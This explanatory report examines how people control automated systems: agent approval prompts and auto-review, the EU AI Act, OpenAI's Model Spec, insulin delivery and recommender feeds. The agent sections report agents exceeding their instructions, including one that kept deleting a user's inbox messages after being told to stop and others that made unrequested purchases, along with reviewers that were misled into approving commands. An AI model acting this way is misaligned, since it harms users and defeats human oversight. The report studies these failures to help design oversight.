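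A fixed list of permitted tools can't account for every change in circumstances. A hotel booking may be refundable until Friday, and a patient can get a cancelled appointment back only if nobody else has taken it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding example in which the automatic check now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

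Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. An agent may have permission to read a calendar and to email a hotel, but it discloses health information if it copies the reason for a medical appointment into the email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A rule that health information must never leave the user's accounts would cover this case better than separate rules for calendars and email.

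Permissions also need enforcement outside the agent, because an instruction in the conversation works only if the agent follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing permissions and human checkpoints into a specification that separate software enforces.

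### How people respond to approval prompts

Many agents ask users to approve actions as they arise. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. If it judged them correctly, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved 99% of those 720 actions.

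An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence that people miss dangerous actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

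The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was arguing for its own automatic alternative.

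Some prompts are also hard to judge, however alert the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Agents had automatic approval in 80 reports and prompts were uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file. A list of the files the command would change would give the user a basis for judging the request.

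Asking people less often may therefore make them more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and finds that sending five hundred can lead to a worse outcome. These results come from a model of fatigue, not a study of people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Suppose a filter reduces prompts enough that a person catches 17% of the dangerous commands they see, instead of 5%. Even if the filter failed to pass on about 70% of the dangerous commands, the person would still catch as many as before.

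Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action, a second saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

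| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Saw flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was working, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The comparison of approval rates is imperfect because "never" rules removed some prompts from the comparison, and perhaps also the people most likely to refuse them. But that can't explain the lower blocking rate, which counts the actions that "never" rules stopped.

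Not every approval was a mistake. In all three groups, more than 80% of those asked approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The session was also too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. Still, the results suggest that advance rules protect people mainly when they settle a decision, and that the third group's "ask" rules mostly postponed the decision.

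Frequent prompts may also lead users to give agents broader permissions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Salerno and colleagues report that 33.6% of their survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired.

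### Automatic review and stepping in

Companies are now replacing many of these prompts with automatic review. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. An AI classifier blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent then looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

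Anthropic reports that in the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so human review would have added little to the automatic check. This applies to people reviewing a stream of routine prompts, and experts examining a single major change might do much better.

In an earlier test of automatic review, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

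OpenAI's version checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, so it doesn't detect harm done inside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that it stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode, and that it caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. They also warn that testers had misled it into approving commands.

Users can stop approving each action without giving up control. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and intervening.

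It's less clear how much harm these interruptions prevent. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), while 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a message.

People may be better at judging a whole plan than individual actions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that users think about plans before agreeing. Approving a plan gives them control over a longer time frame than approving each command, much as an airline manager can change a flight plan without adjusting the engines.

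Agents could ask for human approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents using Claude, although Claude itself classified the actions. At that rate, an agent would stop about once in every 125 actions, but any irreversible action it failed to recognise would go ahead without approval.

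## What end users, deploying organisations and developers each control

An agent that asks before every irreversible action leaves the decision to its user, but its developer has already decided which actions count as irreversible. Both of them control the agent, in different ways. Human control covers at least five separate powers:

- setting the objective, meaning what the system tries to achieve
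- setting limits and thresholds, such as a maximum dose or the score an applicant needs for a loan
- steering or overriding a single output
- stopping the system
- changing the system after release.

Different people usually hold these powers. The end user operates the system or receives its output. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a bank or hospital, and the developer is the organisation that builds it. The affected person is subject to the system's action but may never use the system. In lending, the loan officer is the end user and the applicant is the affected person.

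| Power | Recommender system (films) | Consequential application (loans) | Life-critical system (emergency braking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The streaming company | The bank, using what the developer offers | The car's manufacturer |
| Setting limits and thresholds | The company, with some settings for viewers | The bank, within the law | The manufacturer, within safety rules |
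| Overriding one output | The viewer | The loan officer | The driver, if there is time |
| Stopping the system | The company; a viewer can only leave | The bank | The driver for one car, the manufacturer for all of them |
| Changing it after release | The company | The developer, often with the bank's agreement | The manufacturer, through updates and recalls |
| What the affected person can do | Complain about harmful content | Correct their data or appeal | Nothing at the time; a pedestrian can seek compensation afterwards |

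The bank, rather than the loan officer, sets the score threshold. Two banks can buy the same software and treat the same applicant differently because one accepts a score of 600 and the other requires 680.

A deployer can also undermine a developer's safeguards by using the system for something new. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a self-driving car that relies on an occupant to take over in heavy rain. This safeguard fails if the owner sends children in the car alone. Having the car pull over and wait for instructions may also fail if it is making a delivery with nobody inside to notice a fault.

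### One case at a time, or every case at once

End users act case by case, often with knowledge that the system lacks. A loan officer may know that an applicant's salary payment is missing only because a local employer changed its payroll system last month. Developers act beforehand and affect every case at once, through design, default settings, operating limits and updates.

Suppose a loan system misjudges the income of self-employed people and so wrongly refuses 2% of 50,000 applications a year. An officer who handles 500 of them will see about ten such errors, and may correct each one without suspecting a common cause. The developer could fix the cause of all 1,000 errors with one update, but only if somebody collects the officers' corrections and passes them on. A bad update would also affect every officer's cases, and the officers would have to catch its errors one at a time.

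Manheim and Homewood make a related distinction between control and oversight. They define control as measures that operate before or during use and are meant to prevent failures, such as a programmed limit, a person who approves each output or a shutdown procedure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or give organisations a reason to avoid them. Examples include audits, appeals, accident reports and legal liability. Testing a system for weaknesses before release is also oversight, because the test only finds a problem and somebody must then use a control to fix it.

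This meaning of "control" is narrower than the usual one, which includes correcting a system later. It also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with human quality inspectors. The inspectors are a control that stops faulty goods from leaving the factory if they count as part of the system, but they provide oversight if the system is only the machinery. Management chooses which definition to use, and Manheim and Homewood ask organisations to state that choice, along with the risk each measure addresses and how the measure could fail.

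Distinguishing oversight from control prevents the common mistake of offering oversight where only control would help. An appeal may get a refused applicant a loan, but it can't undo a pedestrian's injuries after a collision. Even for loans, appeals may repair little. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring this by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If 10% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, reviewers recognise 60% of those errors and the bank corrects 90% of those, appeals repair only 5.4% of wrong refusals. Even if reviewers recognised every error, the figure would rise only to 9%, because most wrongly refused applicants never appeal.

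### Who should have the final say?

Users want different things, which is a good reason to let them set objectives. For example, one driver may want the fastest route while another wants to avoid motorways. Local conditions are also a reason to let users override the system. Shneiderman notes that automatic transmissions took decades to become better than most drivers at changing gear, and that drivers can still take control on steep hills or icy roads.

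A loan officer should have to answer for a decision only if they can change it. This doesn't mean the bank must give officers that power, because it could instead let the software decide and take responsibility itself.

The case for developers' limits is strongest when a user's choice endangers someone else. A pedestrian can't negotiate with every passing driver, so a limit built into the car may be their only protection. Predictable misuse is another reason for limits. If a manufacturer knows that some drivers will sleep while a driver-assistance system is on, a warning in the manual isn't enough. Limits can also make up for a lack of skill, since few people can judge whether a change to a dosing algorithm is safe.

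A rule can give an override to some people and not others. Firefighters, for example, can take over elevators. This works because only a few people need the override, and a building can give them a key. It would work less well for parents of injured children, who are harder to identify in advance.

### Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks

In Shneiderman's example, a parent is racing an injured child to hospital. A limiter set at 20 miles per hour over the speed limit would delay them only slightly. On a ten-mile road with a limit of 65, the parent could still drive at 85 and arrive in about seven minutes. Driving at 100 would save about a minute, but the car would carry 38% more energy into a collision. A minute can matter in an emergency, but heavy traffic or a wrong turn could easily add more.

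The example is more persuasive against a limiter that is stricter or has bad information. If a car wrongly detects a 30 zone on a motorway, it would hold the driver to 50, which could endanger everyone around it. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which either warns the driver or works against the accelerator when the car exceeds the speed limit. Drivers can override it or switch it off, so an incorrect limit can't hold them back, but the system gives little protection against drivers who want to speed.

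In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman wrote that he might buy a car with an alcohol interlock, which keeps the car from starting after a failed breath test. He would be even keener to see one required in every car, to protect him from other drivers, but he would be very angry if a false reading stopped him from driving his injured child to hospital. In that emergency, the interlock would be much worse for the parent than the speed limiter, because it would prevent the journey instead of slowing it.

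The share of an alcohol interlock's refusals that are wrong depends on who has to use it. Suppose it stops 95% of drunk drivers and wrongly refuses one sober driver in a thousand. If all drivers must use one and they are drunk at 0.5% of starts, about one refusal in six is a mistake. If the law requires interlocks only for people convicted of drunk driving, and they are drunk at 5% of starts, the share falls to about one in fifty. These illustrative figures show why a limit can suit a high-risk group better than the whole population. A sober driver has the same chance of a wrong refusal in both groups, but in the high-risk group the device prevents more dangerous journeys for each sober driver it obstructs.

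Requiring interlocks in every car could still be right, because drunk drivers kill other people. A second breath test after a short wait would deal with some false readings, and a single emergency start that the car records would help the parent. Some drunk drivers would also use the emergency start, so the manufacturer would have to limit how often it works. The user would then control when to use it, within a limit set by the developer or regulator.

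### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little over hours or days can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. Nobody can remove a dose from the body, although sugar can counteract it.

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes, the algorithm predicts glucose levels, and the pump raises or lowers the flow of insulin. The system can make up to 288 adjustments a day, many of them while the patient is asleep, so the patient cannot approve each one. Most systems still rely on the patient to report meals.

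Patients built automated insulin delivery systems before they could buy them. In 2013, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, set out to make her glucose alarm loud enough to wake her. She worked with Scott Leibrand and others to turn the software into a system that adjusted her insulin pump, and they published the design as OpenAPS in 2015. Other patients developed Loop and AndroidAPS. The projects share code and instructions, and each user builds their own copy.

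The first commercial system of this kind in the United States was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2016. Its automatic mode aimed for 120 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, and the only change users could make to this target was to raise it temporarily to 150, for instance during exercise. Later commercial systems gave users more choice.

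| Power | MiniMed 670G | Open-source system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the glucose target | Medtronic | The patient |
| Setting limits on insulin | Medtronic, with some settings for patient and doctor | The patient, starting from the project's safety limits |
| Overriding the system | The patient, for example with an extra dose | The patient |
| Stopping automatic adjustment | The patient | The patient |
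| Changing the algorithm | Medtronic, with the FDA's approval | Volunteers, or a patient who edits the code |

The arguments for user control are unusually strong in automated insulin delivery. The adult patient is both the end user and the person affected, lives with the disease all day, and may know that a particular walk home always lowers their glucose. Harm to others is less of a concern than with cars, though a patient who drives with low glucose can endanger other people. A child's system is different because a parent makes choices that affect the child.

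The open-source projects also kept some limits. OpenAPS typically changes the pump's flow for 30 minutes at a time, so if the software crashes, the pump returns to its normal programmed rate. AndroidAPS makes users complete a series of objectives before it unlocks more automation, so those who demonstrate the necessary skill can use features that would otherwise be withheld from everyone.

The best trial evidence comes from Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 97 children and adults in New Zealand to an open-source system or to an insulin pump and glucose sensor without automatic adjustment. After 24 weeks, the open-source group spent 71.2% of the time in the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, up from 61.2%. The comparison group's time in range fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. The adjusted difference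 was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had any severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

The trial shows that an algorithm designed by patients can work well, but it doesn't show that patients should control everything. The researchers supplied the system, so participants didn't have to build it alone, and a trial of 97 people can easily miss a rare fatal error. Lewis, a founder of OpenAPS, was one of the researchers. A study by Lum and colleagues (2021) is a better test of self-building. It followed 558 users of Loop for six months, and the users' average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. These users had chosen to build the system and already had good glucose control, so the result may not apply to less confident patients.

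Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a locked commercial system on 168 people and found an advantage of 11 percentage points over a pump and sensor. The New Zealand trial found a 14-point advantage for an open system, but the two trials had different participants, so the difference is little evidence that open systems work better than locked ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from automating the adjustments, whoever holds the other powers.

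Regulators have moved towards combining the two approaches. In 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after one had led to an insulin overdose. That year Medtronic also recalled older insulin pumps because a nearby attacker could send them commands wirelessly. Some patients had relied on the same weakness to control their pumps with their own software.

In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of the patients' Loop software made by the non-profit Tidepool, for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. The clearance does not cover copies of Loop that patients build themselves. Users can adjust their glucose target within limits, while Tidepool is responsible for testing and updates. This division fits the evidence fairly well, since patients keep the choices that depend on their own lives and an organisation looks for rare errors. However, a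 patient with unusual needs may have to wait for an update or go back to an unauthorised system.

### How the EU AI Act divides human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides responsibility for high-risk systems between deployers and providers (roughly, developers). The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications and some safety components among the high-risk uses.

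Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
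- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter for life-critical systems. If an insulin pump's stop button cut off all insulin, it would eventually endanger the patient, so a safer design returns the pump to its programmed rate.

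The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A bank, for example, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The bank therefore breaks the rules if it forbids its loan officers to use an override that the provider has built.

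This division of control leaves two gaps. Article 14 requires systems to let people notice and correct errors, but doesn't guarantee that they will. A bank could train its officers, give them authority and still find that they approve nearly everything. The second gap is that affected people have much less power than the other parties. Deployers must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but none of these articles lets an applicant override or stop anything. Article 14 adds protection for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, by generally requiring two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Member states or the EU can waive this requirement for police and border control, where a false match may do the most harm.

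These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

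The transition rules also affect the power to change a system after release. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without the new duties until it makes a significant design change, when the full duties apply. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it could discourage them from making major safety improvements.

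Many life-critical systems are outside this arrangement. Articles 14 and 26 don't directly apply to cars and aircraft, which come under separate EU laws, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. A patient who runs an insulin controller at home isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The arrangement therefore suits a bank with trained staff much better than a driver or a patient.

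### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, divides control over general-purpose AI in a similar way. OpenAI revised it in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Developers here are businesses and programmers who build on OpenAI's models, so a bank that used one to answer customers would be a developer under the Spec and a deployer under EU law.

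According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, only the Spec can contain root-level rules, which neither developers nor users can change. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can implicitly override weaker guidelines. The revision moved a principle about controlling and reporting side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

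The Spec also covers choices that users may regret. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model can raise the likely consequences and help the person reconsider, but it shouldn't replace their decision with its prediction of what they would eventually want. This resembles a speed warning that the driver can ignore. OpenAI's firm boundaries are closer to an interlock and exist for similar reasons, since a harmful request may endanger people outside the conversation who, as in lending, can't instruct the system themselves.

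OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That makes the company's limits less certain than a pump's. A pump can enforce a maximum dose with a simple check outside the dosing algorithm, while a model has to recognise that a rule applies to a request before it can follow the rule. Manheim and Homewood count training a model to do this as a control applied in advance, and note that users with enough access may get around it by retraining the model. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also gives up most of its power to stop or change the copies other people run. The volunteers behind OpenAPS are in a similar position, because they can publish a safer version but can't make any patient install it.

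## Recommender systems: the controls users get and whether they work

People control a social media feed mainly by changing what it shows next, through buttons, settings and their own viewing. They don't approve each post before it appears, and checking posts one at a time would take more effort than it saved. How well a control works depends on where it enters the ranking process and how much weight it has there.

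### From candidate posts to the screen

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. As X (2026) describes it, the feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere, and one model ranks them all. BestHub's *Inside X’s New For‑You Recommendation Pipeline* sets out the steps that follow each request for the feed:

1. The software gathers information about the user.
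2. It collects candidate posts from several sources.
3. It adds details about each post and filters out unsuitable ones.
4. A model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it.
5. The software combines these predictions into a score and selects the posts with the highest scores.
6. A final set of filters removes duplicates and applies brand-safety rules.

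The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … + wₙ × Pₙ

Each P is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. A guide by dicemanorama to X's code lists 19 actions, with negative weights for the unwelcome ones.

Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to a like, 2 to watching a video to the end and −20 to pressing "Not interested". For a cooking video, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 50% chance that the user watches to the end and a 1% chance that they press the button. The video's score is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. After the user presses the button on a similar video, the model might raise that 1% to 3%, which lowers the score to 0.5. A travel video with a score of 0.7 would now rank above it. If the button's weight were only −5, the cooking video's score would fall from 1.05 to 0.95 and it would still rank above the travel video, so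 the user would see no change after pressing the button.

Other controls act at other steps:

| Control | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a post "Not interested" | Predictions for similar posts | It has little weight, or later viewing outweighs it |
| Following accounts or choosing topics | Which posts become candidates, and their predictions | The platform adds many posts from elsewhere |
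| Blocking accounts or words | Which posts the filters remove | Creators use new accounts or coded spellings |
| Deleting or resetting history | The information about the user | New viewing rebuilds the old profile |
| Giving written instructions | Candidates, filters or scores, depending on the design | The software misinterprets the request |
| Choosing a feed without profiling | Whether the user's past behaviour affects the ranking | The setting is hidden, reverts or costs the user other features |
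| Choosing an outside ranking service | Who selects and ranks the posts | Few people look for one, or its operator stops maintaining it |

Blocking is the most predictable of these controls because the filters remove blocked posts before scoring. "Not interested" changes only one of many predictions, so its effect has to be measured.

### Does "Not interested" work?

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the button on TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts. Each account first simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on the topic among the next 200 in its feed. Cooking and betting each came to make up 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. In accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the videos and the other two topics 1.5% each.

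The researchers then copied these viewing histories to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. In a first test on cooking, they ran two accounts for each behaviour:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos among the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

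The last figure wasn't significantly different from the figure for an account with no history of watching cooking videos. It also means each account pressed the button only nine or ten times on average. Because these accounts watched each video before rejecting it, the button had to outweigh a sign of interest.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each topic. Pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

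The effect didn't always last. For another 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. In 11 of 15 runs, an account that switched from skipping the topic to watching it got significantly more of it than one that kept skipping. The same happened in five of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it's not clear that the feed did anything wrong. The accounts watched every video they received on the topic, and a person who does that may have become interested in cooking again. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch betting videos the same way and badly want the feed not to respond. Viewing data can't distinguish these cases, but a lasting setting that excludes betting could, because the user would choose it once, at a calmer moment.

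The button probably works less well for real people than it did for these accounts. Kaplan and colleagues point out that their accounts rejected unwanted videos more persistently than people might, and that many users say the button doesn't work for them. Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, which used data from more than 20,000 volunteers, found that "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations. The two studies covered different platforms and measured different things, so persistence can't explain the whole gap between their results.

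Many people also don't know that the buttons exist. On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find "Not interested". *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 adults in the United States about YouTube's controls. About 56% already knew of "Not interested", but only 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel". Respondents rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for "Not interested".

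Users can also give feedback carelessly. In the news recommendation experiment in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), participants voted articles up or down. Ten science articles contained an instruction to press a particular button, and 44 of the 146 participants failed to follow at least five of these instructions. The researchers could exclude these people, but a commercial platform that learns from votes has no such check. It is therefore reasonable for a platform to respond cautiously to a single press, even though the button may then seem to have little effect to someone who meant it.

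### Sliders and written instructions

A button press doesn't show why a user rejected a recommendation. Someone who rejects a betting video may object to gambling, to the presenter or to having seen the same clip twice. Platforms have begun to offer more precise controls. In November 2025 YouTube started testing written requests for its home page, and in December Instagram began letting users in the United States view and edit the topics behind their video recommendations.

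Researchers have prototyped more extensive controls. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed sliders that set how much five kinds of data affect recommendations: demographics, searches, interactions such as clicks, declared interests and social connections. Another setting lets users favour either recent or long-term behaviour. A coloured icon on each video shows which kind of data contributed most, so a user who turns up "interactions" should see more icons of that colour. The 19 people who tried the prototype said these features helped them understand how their actions affected what they saw. But it was a mock-up, so the study can't show whether the sliders would improve a real feed.

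An earlier design lets news readers set the proportion of articles that AI recommends, down to 0%. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to test it on 500 people, divided among five versions of a news site with different controls. Everyone would see the same 12 headlines whatever they chose. This is a sensible way to isolate how a control makes people feel, but a control that has no effect on the feed could still score well. A company that judges its controls by satisfaction surveys runs the same risk, which it can avoid by also measuring what changes in the feed, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

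Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, built a working tool for making feeds on the social network Bluesky. Seven people tried an early version, and ten then compared three sets of controls, each adding to the one before. They used broad controls to set the general direction, buttons on posts to refine the results and filters to remove things. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. People's experience depended more on whether they could check what a change had done and fix it if it went wrong. With so few participants, this is only suggestive, but it may explain some of the frustration with "Not interested", which usually gives users no way to check its effect.

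### The right to a feed without profiling

In the European Union, Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, Article 27(3) requires it to let users choose between them at any time, through a control "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service that shows the ranked content.

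Article 27 covers online platforms generally, but Article 38 covers only very large platforms and search engines (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, these services must offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which here means using personal data, such as a person's past viewing, to predict what they will like. A smaller platform with only one ranking doesn't have to add another.

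Neither article makes the feed without profiling the default or requires it to be good. To meet the duty, Meta lets Facebook and Instagram users choose a chronological feed. Gamble's *European TikTok Users Now Have Option to Opt Out of Personalized Content* describes how TikTok replaces personalised "For You" videos with popular ones for users who opt out. TikTok also shows them posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. A viewer who wants cooking videos but doesn't want TikTok to track their viewing may find the popular videos useless.

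Based on checks of YouTube's website and apps in February 2026, the digital rights network EDRi found that users could get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their YouTube history and losing their record of past videos. The account setup screens mentioned the history setting, but not that users had to turn it off to get these recommendations. EDRi reported the findings in its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which it filed with Belgium's regulator in March.

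This is a complainant's account, and YouTube could argue in its defence that deleting the history removes the data that profiling would use. But a service can keep a list of watched videos for the user's reference without using it to rank anything. Tying the list to ranking makes people give up a useful record to get a choice that the law already grants them.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how it offered users a feed without profiling. Bits of Freedom (2025) objected that Meta hid this feed behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as messages. The apps also switched back to the profiled feed when a user closed them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the group and its allies complained to Ireland's regulator in April 2025. When Meta refused to make changes, Bits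 of Freedom began urgent proceedings in Amsterdam.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that users take a deliberate step when they choose a feed without profiling, and that they aren't deciding to reverse that choice when they move to another part of the app. It also reasoned that having to choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to make the same choice 3,650 times a year.

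The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they move around the app or close it, and to make the option easy to reach where it was not. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta argued that the measures should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October. It also argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them in about three.

The order still came too late for the election. On 28 October the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year, because two weeks wasn't a realistic deadline. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but kept about 4% of users on the old design until at least mid-March, saying it needed to fix technical problems.

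In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

The court thought most people would recognise the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram as a menu, so it rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that the alternative wasn't easy enough to find. It also disregarded the complaint about lost features, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a claim to it. Meta could therefore obey the orders and still make the alternative less convenient to use.

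The legal question isn't settled, because these rulings were on provisional measures. Meta stopped contesting the breach in the appeal, but it still disagrees and says it will argue the point in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the European Commission hasn't issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so a final ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how other countries apply it.

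In August 2026, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders. Confirming this took months of repeated testing, because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often shows different designs to different groups of users. A missing option could have been a bug, an experiment or a breach, so a regulator that checks one phone on one day could easily get the wrong answer.

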